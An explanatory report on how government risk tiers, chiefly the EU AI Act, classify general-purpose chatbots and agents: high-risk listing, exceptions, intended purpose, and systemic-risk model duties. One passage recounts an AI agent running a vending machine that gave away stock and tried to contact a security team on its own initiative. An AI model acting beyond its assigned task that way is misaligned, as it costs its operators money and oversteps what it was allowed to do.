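# How government risk tiers for AI uses handle general-purpose models and agents

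## What a risk tier does, and why general-purpose systems are hard to place

A risk tier is a class of AI uses or systems to which a law or policy attaches a fixed set of duties. Governments that use tiers assign them according to what a system is for, with heavy duties on a few uses, such as scoring people for loans, and light duties or none on the rest. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, cites an estimate made while the EU's AI law was being drafted that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

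Four government risk-tier schemes differ in whom they bind, and only the EU's reaches private companies directly. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies that sell AI systems or models in the EU, wherever they are based, and organizations that use AI systems there. In the United States, rules from the White House budget office bind civilian federal agencies in their own use of AI. US military and intelligence agencies follow separate policies for their national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military and related work. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds Canadian federal departments. A bank that scores loan applicants in Chicago or Toronto and has no business in Europe falls under none of the four.

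### Four steps

Placing a use of AI in a risk tier starts with describing the use case, which is a particular task, in a particular setting, for which someone uses an AI system. "AI in banking" is too vague to place, but "a bank uses software to estimate whether a person who applies for a loan will repay it" is precise enough, because it includes the task, the organization and the person affected. The entries on the EU's list are about this specific. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) breaks them down into a purpose, an AI capability, a deployer (the organization that uses the system) and the person subject to the system.

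It matters who writes the description. In the EU, the provider does, meaning the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The provider states the system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. In schemes that bind only governments, the agency that wants to use the system describes the planned use.

The next step is to match the description to a list or a score. With a list, lawmakers have weighed the risks in advance and in the abstract. A company checks whether its use is listed, and how dangerous its own product is hardly matters, though the EU Act allows some exceptions. Canada uses a score. A department answers a questionnaire about the system it plans, and the answers add or remove points. Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment to the Treasury Board Secretariat, described the tool in *The Government of Canada’s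 Algorithmic Impact Assessment* while it was still in development. Corriveau listed five areas for the scoring, from the effect on people to the handling of data, and a result between level 1 and level 4. Scoring was the team's greatest challenge, and it had built two methods but thought neither was optimal. A score can cover a use that nobody foresaw, which a list cannot, but somebody has to justify the weights.

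The tier then determines the duties. A provider in the EU's high-risk tier must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of its data and arrange for human oversight. The provider of an ordinary chatbot must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. In Corriveau's account of the Canadian tool, a level 1 project needs much less peer review than a level 4 project. Because the duties come as a package, a system placed one tier too low escapes all the duties of the higher tier, while one placed too high has to meet them all unnecessarily.

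The last step is to review both the placement of individual systems and the list of high-risk uses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to update their assessment of a system on a schedule and when its functionality or scope changes. The European Commission must review the EU's list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it.

### Why use, and where the idea comes from

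Governments sort AI by use because the same technique can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) gives the example of a chatbot, which presents very different risks when it summarizes a long article than when it gives medical advice. A single rule for all chatbots would be too strict for the summary or too lenient for the advice. Sorting by use also saves effort. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) defines risk-based regulation as targeting the highest-risk activities, which lowers the burden on the others.

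None of this makes tiers necessary. The UK government made the argument but, instead of proposing a list of high-risk uses, left existing regulators to judge the risks in their own sectors, guided by five general principles.

Governments that built tiers borrowed from two older practices. One is EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product against the law's essential requirements, puts the CE mark on it, and may then sell it anywhere in the Union. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) placed the first draft of the AI Act in this tradition. The concept of intended purpose comes from the same body of law, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out. It suits products such as ladders and pressure cookers, whose makers know how people will use them.

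The other source is impact assessment, in which a public body works out the likely consequences of a project before going ahead. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), published by the AI Now Institute, proposed that agencies examine automated decision systems in a similar way to a project's environmental effects. Canada's requirement for such assessments took effect in April 2019. Since then, its employment and transportation agencies, veterans' department and federal police have all put systems through the assessment, according to *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024).

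Product safety law covers a product and its maker, and impact assessment covers a project and the people it will affect. Both depend on someone knowing in advance what the product or project will do. This was a reasonable expectation for most AI of the 2010s, since a program that ranked prospective tenants, for example, did only that.

### Models, systems, uses and agents

General-purpose AI breaks the assumption, and explaining how requires distinguishing a model from a system and a system from its uses. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workable definition for current neural networks. A model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of the calculations). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

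The same language model can be built into systems that the EU Act classifies differently. A software firm might use it in a spelling aid that underlines mistakes as people type, while a bank connects it to its files on loan applicants and has it rate how likely each of them is to repay. The model's parameters are identical in both systems, but the spelling aid carries hardly any duties, while the credit check is on the high-risk list. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that will help enforce the Act, explains that a model is a component that ends up in systems with different classifications, depending on the intended purpose. The model on its own has no particular purpose, so it has no place on a list of uses. The EU deals with general-purpose models under separate rules, which sort them by capability.

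Now suppose the software firm puts the same model behind a chat window and sells it to offices for whatever the staff need. This product is a general-purpose system, meaning that it is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes. The same person may check spelling with it and, an hour later, paste in a loan applicant's file.

In practice the line between model and system is less clear than the example suggests. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organizations, and found that they draw this line inconsistently. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The line determines who is responsible when something goes wrong. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application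 called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the components the developers had added around the model, not to the model itself.

An agent is an AI system that takes in information, chooses steps and carries out actions through tools. The EU Act does not contain the term, but the European Commission treats agents as covered because an agent is ordinarily an AI system with a general-purpose model inside it. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), agents break a goal into smaller tasks, use outside software such as databases and web browsers, and go through the intermediate steps without a person approving each one. Their actions change things outside the system, for instance by sending an email or making a payment, and they adjust their plans to the results. Nannini and colleagues regard the use of outside tools as the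 critical difference from a bare language model, which only produces text and leaves it to a person to act on it.

### Where the four steps run into trouble

Risk tiers suit systems with a single use, but one system can have many. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that regulators spent a decade building tools for systems with a single task. Hiring, lending and tenant-screening programs raise much the same worries about fairness and explanation, so one set of duties could cover them all. A general-purpose model can do that work too, but it can also write children's stories, which raise worries about unsuitable content, or computer code, which raises worries about security holes.

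The duties are also hard to apply to general-purpose models. The developer of a lending model can test it on past loans held back from training and count how often it was right. No set of right answers covers everything people will do with a general-purpose model, and Wang and colleagues add that the same model may behave quite differently after two firms adapt it with their own instructions or further training.

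Suppose a manager gives an office chatbot ten job applications and asks for the best three. Nobody bought the chatbot for hiring, and nobody told anyone it would be used that way. If a regulator assigned its tier by the most serious thing it can do, almost every chatbot would be high-risk, and using one to draft a letter would carry the duties of a hiring tool. A tier based on the uses the provider advertises would miss the manager's request. Assigning a tier to each use separately is the most exact method, but it depends on somebody in each office noticing that a new use has begun.

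A chatbot can rank job applicants in response to a one-line request, so an assessment may miss that use. A spreadsheet can rank applicants too, and no one puts spreadsheets in a risk tier, but someone has to build the ranking. That work tends to leave a project, a budget and a record that an assessment can catch.

Even a description of a single use is unreliable for an agent, because it doesn't include the steps the agent will take. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) starts with an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude had to choose the stock, set the prices and make a profit, which is about as mild as a use can be. Over a month it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and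 a red tie, and tried to contact the company's security team when someone told it that it was a computer program. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000.

The sums were trivial, and better models make fewer such blunders, but tiering would be difficult even without them. A competent agent takes steps that nobody wrote down beforehand, and those steps can move it from one tier to another. Nannini and colleagues find that most agents share the same basic construction, and that their legal treatment depends on the field they work in, the actions they take and whose rights those actions affect. The EU Act sets modest duties for a customer service agent that answers questions and handles refunds, but the agent is high-risk if it becomes part of decisions on credit or insurance.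 With ordinary software, a person makes that connection and can stop to check whether the tier still applies. An agent with wide enough access might make the connection itself while clearing a backlog of emails, by working out which late payers should get more time.

A system's abilities can also change after approval. A provider may replace the model inside a product with a stronger one, or a deployer may connect an office assistant to the payment system. Some agents act on a memory of past work, so their behavior shifts without an update. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU Act tacitly assumes that a system's boundary can be drawn when it goes into service and that its risks stay roughly stable afterward. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

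That conclusion concerns agents already in the high-risk tier, where the provider has to anticipate such changes and a substantial modification may require a new assessment. Lower tiers have fewer requirements that would catch such changes. The European Commission's general position is that the evolution of an AI system has, in principle, no legal consequences. A spelling aid whose underlying model has learned to read contracts and send emails stays in its original tier as long as its intended purpose is still spelling.

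## The EU AI Act: when a many-purpose system counts as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a provider determines its own system's risk tier, and public authorities can check the result. The provider first decides whether its product is an AI system and whether the Act bans what the product does. It then checks whether the system is high-risk, either under the rules for regulated products or because its use is on a list in the Act. If the use is on the list, an exception may still apply. For an office chatbot or an agent, the tier depends heavily on how the provider describes the product.

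The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the fullest official explanation of the steps. They came out on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline in the Act. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. Comments closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

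### Is it AI, and is it allowed?

The Act covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Plenty of automated software does not infer in this sense, so the Act does not cover it. Anything built on a language model does, so chatbots and agents clearly qualify. Banks have used statistical models for years, but DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes how hard they find it to tell which of these count as AI systems and where one system ends and the next begins.

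The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, inferring employees' emotions and, from December 2026, generating sexual images of real people without their consent. Other systems may be sold on the terms the Act sets.

### Two routes into the high-risk tier

One route to high-risk status is for regulated products. Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale.

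In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) narrowed the definition of a safety component, because lawmakers thought the old one was unclear and could pull too many systems into the high-risk tier. Article 6 as amended, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves out systems that only assist users, save time or add convenience, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. A voice assistant that helps a nurse find a menu on an infusion pump would probably be outside the tier, but not if a wrong answer could change the dose. A chatbot sold to offices is unrelated to these products, so its tier depends on the other route.

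That route is the list in Annex III, which Article 6(2) brings into the high-risk tier. It has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these eight areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of the few specific uses listed there. The Commission can add uses, but they must fall within the eight areas and be at least as risky as those already listed.

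For hiring, the relevant entry is point 4(a), on recruitment and selection, which covers targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. In the European Commission's reading, recruitment begins when an employer starts looking for candidates, even before it opens a formal procedure, and lasts until there is a contract. The Commission also includes freelancers, so a platform that ranks self-employed workers for its customers is high-risk. A tool is covered if it has an appreciable influence on the decision, even if it does not make the decision.

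Two of the Commission's examples show how much the tier depends on a system's use rather than its technique. In one, an AI system compares CVs with a job description and scores the applicants for a recruiter. In the other, a system makes the comparison for an applicant and advises them on how to improve their CV. The comparison is much the same, and a general-purpose chatbot can do either job, but only the recruiter's tool is high-risk. The applicant's tool is not on the list of high-risk uses because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees the advice.

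### The four exceptions

A system whose use is on the list can still escape the tier under Article 6(3), on the ground that it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system fits one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a written decision. If it proposes a substantially different result, it no longer counts as improving.
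- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher whose grading has become inconsistent, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a claim for benefits.

A system has to meet only one of the four conditions to qualify for an exception, and the provider does not have to assess its risk separately. The European Commission wants the exceptions read narrowly, though, because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. Its hiring examples include several pairs of similar-looking tools in which one is high-risk and the other is not.

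| Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter supplies | Works out for itself which qualifications the job needs |
| Checks with the bar association that an applicant is a member | Combines records and online activity into a risk score for the applicant |
| Puts the contents of CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Searches databases and online profiles and draws up a shortlist |
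| Audits past hiring decisions using anonymized data | Looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters who made them |

The tools on the left handle information about applicants, or about decisions that are already over. Those on the right evaluate a person or decide what an employer will look for. The Commission draws the same distinction when it discusses sorting. A system that files documents under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary" performs a procedural task, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" makes a value judgment, so the exception does not cover it.

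None of the exceptions apply to a system that profiles people. The Act takes the term "profiling" from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgment. A language model that reads a CV and comments on whether the applicant would do well in the job is almost certainly profiling. The tool in the last row of the table is high-risk because it profiles recruiters, even though looking for unusual decisions would otherwise fit an exception.

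Another reason Article 6(3) does little for general-purpose systems is that each exception covers only systems that the provider *intends* for a limited purpose. An interview scheduler can meet that condition, but an office chatbot that can schedule interviews, summarize CVs and rank applicants can't, at least not as a whole.

A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale. This document must state the system's intended purpose, the listed use it falls under, the exception that applies and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form, but the European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement because they thought it crucial for supervision. Authorities can ask for the document, overrule the provider and fine it if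 it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules.

### Why a person in the loop does not change the tier

For the European Commission, hiring software can be on the Act's list of high-risk uses even if a recruiter makes the final choice, as many providers say of their products. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight is hardly a reason to exempt them. For example, the Commission considers a tool that sorts applicants into a "top 5" high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to recruiters' decisions, even though they are free to ignore it.

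In the background check example, the software labels each applicant low, medium or high risk, and a caseworker reviews the files. In a large hiring round, the employer may drop the applicants labelled high risk before anybody opens their files, so the caseworker's review can't help them.

Human involvement matters for the exceptions, where it can help show that a task is only preparatory or that a person had already finished the work. The exception for detecting patterns requires a proper review, in which a person re-examines the original evidence as well as the software's result. A provider can't leave the high-risk tier simply by requiring someone to approve the output.

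This is strict on an employer who reads every application and uses the ranking only as a check. But a provider has to classify its product before selling it, so it could not determine a tier that depended on how carefully its customers would use the product.

### Duties and dates

Besides risk management, data checks, logging and human oversight, a provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation and make the system accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. After the sale, the provider must monitor its performance. Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and watch for problems. Some, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

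The EU AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires providers to test a system against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance and that suit its intended purpose. Their data must also suit the people on whom they intend the system to be used. This is hard to do for a chatbot intended for hiring, lending and school admissions.

None of this applies yet, and neither do the classification rules. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The amending regulation moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

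The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without standards, each provider has to interpret the Act's general wording for itself. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page the Parliament's researchers keep up to date, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, was out by October 2026.

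Systems that reach the market before the new dates need not meet the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Chatbot providers change their products often, so the exemption may not last long for them.

### Paragraph 12: when silence counts as intention

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and an advertisement is as much evidence of it as a manual. Something the system could do normally doesn't count if nobody presents it as doing that. For example, the European Commission says that software for comparing suppliers' bids doesn't become a hiring tool just because a bidder might be self-employed, unless in practice it chooses the person rather than the proposal.

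Paragraph 12 of the draft covers providers that present a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission will deem the system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes it high-risk. This holds in particular where the system is capable of such uses and people can be expected to try them. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote them. Limits must be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

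Take again the office chatbot that a manager uses to pick the best three of ten job applicants. Suppose its website promises help with any task at work, and none of its documents mention hiring. Under paragraph 12, it is high-risk from the day it goes on sale, even if no customer ever uses it for hiring. It is also high-risk if its terms forbid use in hiring but a demonstration video shows a manager using it to draw up a shortlist. It is not high-risk if the website, the contract and the manual all state that customers must not use it to assess applicants or for anything else on the list.

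Many real products are likely to fall in between. Their terms exclude the listed uses, but their advertising promises help with everything without showing any of those uses. Their classification then depends on whether such advertising "effectively provides for" high-risk uses, and paragraph 12 contains no example that settles this.

Law firms disagree about how much of this is new. Hogan Lovells, in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), calls it "a very significant expansion" that could bring both the providers and the deployers of chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. Because the tier applies to the system rather than to each use, a company that used such a chatbot only for drafting letters would still be using a high-risk system, and paragraph 12 would not change that.

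DLA Piper thinks the customer decides what a many-purpose system is for, and may therefore take on the provider's duties when the use is high-risk. It thinks the draft largely confirms this. But it also reads paragraph 12 as presuming that broadly marketed products have high-risk purposes, which the provider can rebut only by clearly excluding those purposes in all its documents. That may be a high bar, because many providers openly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

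The two firms nearly agree about a chatbot sold as good for everything, since both think its provider has to exclude the listed uses or accept the high-risk tier. They differ over what the law was before. DLA Piper starts from the view that customers set a system's intended purpose by using it. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose by what the provider intends. It would also leave little need for Article 25's separate rule on customers who change that purpose.

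Whether paragraph 12 is an expansion depends on the product. If a provider's sales pages show its chatbot screening CVs, the paragraph adds almost nothing, because the Act's definition of intended purpose already covers sales material. If the provider never mentions hiring, the paragraph treats its silence as an intention, and there are good reasons to doubt that the Act goes so far. The definition refers to a *specific* context of use, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for things that people will predictably do with a system outside its intended purpose. The Commission insists on separating the two in paragraph 10, but then relies on foreseeability in paragraph 12.

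The new ban on sexual images is further evidence. It covers systems made to produce such images, and also systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Lawmakers amended Article 6 in the same regulation and could have added a similar test there, but did not add one.

The case for paragraph 12 is largely practical. Without it, a provider could sell one product to personnel departments across Europe by promising that it can do anything, yet have none of the duties of a smaller company that sells a CV-ranking tool. There is also a textual argument, since a promise to help with any task is a statement about use, and hiring is a task. The Court of Justice could well accept this argument for a provider that makes such a promise but reject it for one that says little about what its product is for.

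If the final version keeps the paragraph, it may lead more providers to exclude high-risk uses than to comply with the high-risk rules. The test depends on how the provider describes its system and does not require it to block any use. A provider can leave the tier by adding the same few sentences to all its documents, even if its chatbot still ranks job applicants for anyone who asks. The exclusion can hurt sales, because a provider that wants personnel departments as customers can hardly tell them not to use its product for hiring.

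The Commission will also play a large part in enforcing its own interpretation. The amending regulation gives the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own model, with exceptions for some sectors. These would include the chatbots of the biggest AI developers. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model will generally answer to a national authority, which might interpret the paragraph differently.

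### When the customer becomes the provider

If the provider has properly excluded hiring, the manager's request is outside the intended purpose, and Article 25(1)(c) applies. That provision gives the duties of a provider to anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk, and it explicitly covers general-purpose systems. The employer would then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment for a chatbot that it did not build and can't inspect. Article 25 also gives these duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

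An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot for hiring might not get much help from the chatbot's original provider. Article 25(2) obliges that provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the provider out of the high-risk tier can therefore also release it from helping a customer who ends up there. Few employers could meet the duties without that help, so for most of them the rule effectively bans using the chatbot for hiring.

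The threshold for modifying an intended purpose is unclear. According to DLA Piper, directing a many-purpose system to a high-risk use may be enough. One could also argue that an organization modifies the purpose only when it adopts the new use, for example by putting it in a written procedure or building a template for it. A single request by one manager would then be misuse. The European Commission has left the details to separate guidelines on Article 25, which it was still preparing in May.

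Paragraph 12 complicates this further because Article 25(1)(c) applies to systems that have not been classified as high-risk. If the chatbot is already high-risk because its provider marketed it for everything, the employer is only a deployer, and the heavier duties stay with the provider. Two employers could make the same request of two nearly identical chatbots and have quite different obligations, depending on what each provider wrote in its documents. The wording does not settle who is responsible if a provider should have classified its chatbot as high-risk but did not.

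### Several tools in one workflow

The European Commission prevents providers from avoiding the high-risk tier by dividing a hiring tool into parts that each fit an exception. It treats AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and the parts then lose their exceptions. A purely procedural component can keep its exception only if it is separable and nothing it produces shapes the decision.

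The same applies to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. An agent might file CVs in a database, confirm professional memberships, acknowledge applications and book interviews. The Commission exempts a tool that does any one of these tasks, and an agent that did only these four might be exempt too. If it also chose whom to invite to interview, the whole agent would be high-risk, including the part that acknowledges applications.

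Paragraph 90 of the draft is stricter. There the Commission denies the exceptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring that the whole serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would make an interview scheduler high-risk just because it was part of an agent. The Commission probably did not mean that, since the passage refers back to its earlier discussion (though it gives the wrong paragraph number), but the final version should make this clear.

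Even the sensible version of the rule is difficult to apply to an agent that plans its own steps. Suppose a recruiter with 200 applicants tells the agent to fill next week's ten interview slots. The Commission exempts interview schedulers because they have no part in selecting candidates, but this agent has to choose which ten applicants to book. Although no one configured it to select candidates, whether selection was part of its intended purpose depends on what the provider wrote about it. If the provider sold it as an agent for any office task, paragraph 12 would make it high-risk before the recruiter gave it any instructions.

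## The EU AI Act: the separate tier for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI only by use. A general-purpose model had no tier until a company built it into a product for a listed purpose. ChatGPT and its competitors arrived while lawmakers were still negotiating, and the European Parliament and the Council proposed different rules for these models.

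The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its text in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text would have extended a version of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use, unless the provider in good faith excluded all such uses in its instructions. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 placed duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used. In December 2023 negotiators dropped the Council's rule and settled on a version of the Parliament's idea, which became Chapter V of the Act. This is awkward for the Commission, because paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines now treats broadly marketed chatbots in much the same way as the dropped rule would have.

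Chapter V has applied since August 2025. It sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for models with "systemic risk". A developer that builds its own model into a hiring tool has duties under Chapter V for the model and separate high-risk duties for the tool.

### Which models count

The definition that goes with the EU AI Act's *Article 51* describes a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, so the Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations such as one multiplication)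 and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The test is only a guide, so a large model that can only transcribe speech could fall outside the definition, while a smaller one with a wide range of abilities could still qualify.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also inform companies that build products on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers who release their model under a free and open license and make its parameters public may be exempt from all of these duties except the copyright policy and the summary.

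None of these duties requires anyone to check whether the model is dangerous. They mainly help companies further down the supply chain. Nannini and colleagues point out that a firm building an agent on someone else's model has to obtain the model's documentation and account for its known limitations in the firm's own risk management, which the Act requires for high-risk systems. An employer that turns a finished office chatbot into a hiring tool gets less help, because the documentation goes to firms that build the model into a system.

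Companies that adapt a model rarely become its provider. Under the European Commission's threshold, a firm takes on a provider's duties only if its further training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and even then it only has to document its own changes. A bank that retrains a large model on its loan files will use far less than that. Connecting a model to a payment system or a web browser involves no training, so it can't make a company the model's provider, however much it changes what the model can do.

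### Systemic risk

The higher level is for risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. These risks may threaten public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to measure, a model is presumed under Article 51 to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model. The Commission must update the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated.

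The European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces the notification procedure, which can start before the model exists. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and developers usually plan the computation for a training run in advance. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that doesn't comply while waiting for an answer risks breaching them.

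It is debatable whether great ability alone should put a model in this tier. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model with near-perfect safeguards could be among the most advanced and still pose no systemic risk, so classification should depend on both ability and risk. The Act partly allows for this, since a provider can cite its model's "specific characteristics" to contest the classification, but the provider bears the burden of proof. However, safeguards seem a poor reason to exempt a model, because its provider would then no longer be obliged to maintain them.

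A model below the threshold can still enter the tier if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the computation, cost or energy that went into training
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
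- test results and abilities, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

Unlike the high-risk list, Annex XIII includes how independently an AI acts, but only as evidence of whether the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. A provider can request a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

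### What the rules ask about agents

The Act has no tier for agents, and the European Commission doesn't think it needs one. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the Commission's help site, calls the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "sufficient to cover AI agents". The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people therefore apply to agents, and may require safeguards in their design. The underlying model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

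The Commission calls these views preliminary and has devoted one lot of a call for tenders to testing agents. Its answer establishes that the Act applies to agents, which few people doubt, but leaves open the harder problem of how a provider should classify an agent that chooses its own steps.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act sets more detailed duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice* or by persuading the Commission that other measures are adequate.

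*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers agents in three places. Its list of sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to operate autonomously and plan far ahead, as well as its access to tools, the degree of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems. Under its testing provisions, providers have to evaluate a model in conditions that match its expected use, with equivalent tools and surrounding software, so a company that sells its model as an agent can't rely on tests of the model alone answering questions. Its suggested safeguards include ways of identifying agents, special protocols for communication between them and tools for monitoring incidents, but providers may choose others.

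Signatories must do this work throughout a model's life, including before release, and may go ahead with development or use only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. They must also report incidents within deadlines, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

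The Code doesn't bind customers, so it can't cover what happens after they install an agent. A model developer can test its model with the tools it expects people to connect, but the customer decides whether the agent may send money or delete files. Nannini and colleagues note that the delayed technical standards on high-risk systems will cover human oversight of the finished product, but an agent outside that tier won't have to meet them.

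### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had duties under Chapter V since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms the AI Office will look at, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that want to complain about the provider of a model they build on. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

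The European Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it may also request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Before August the Commission had less leverage. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

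The AI Office may not use its formal powers often. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, it has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use them when discussions aren't enough.

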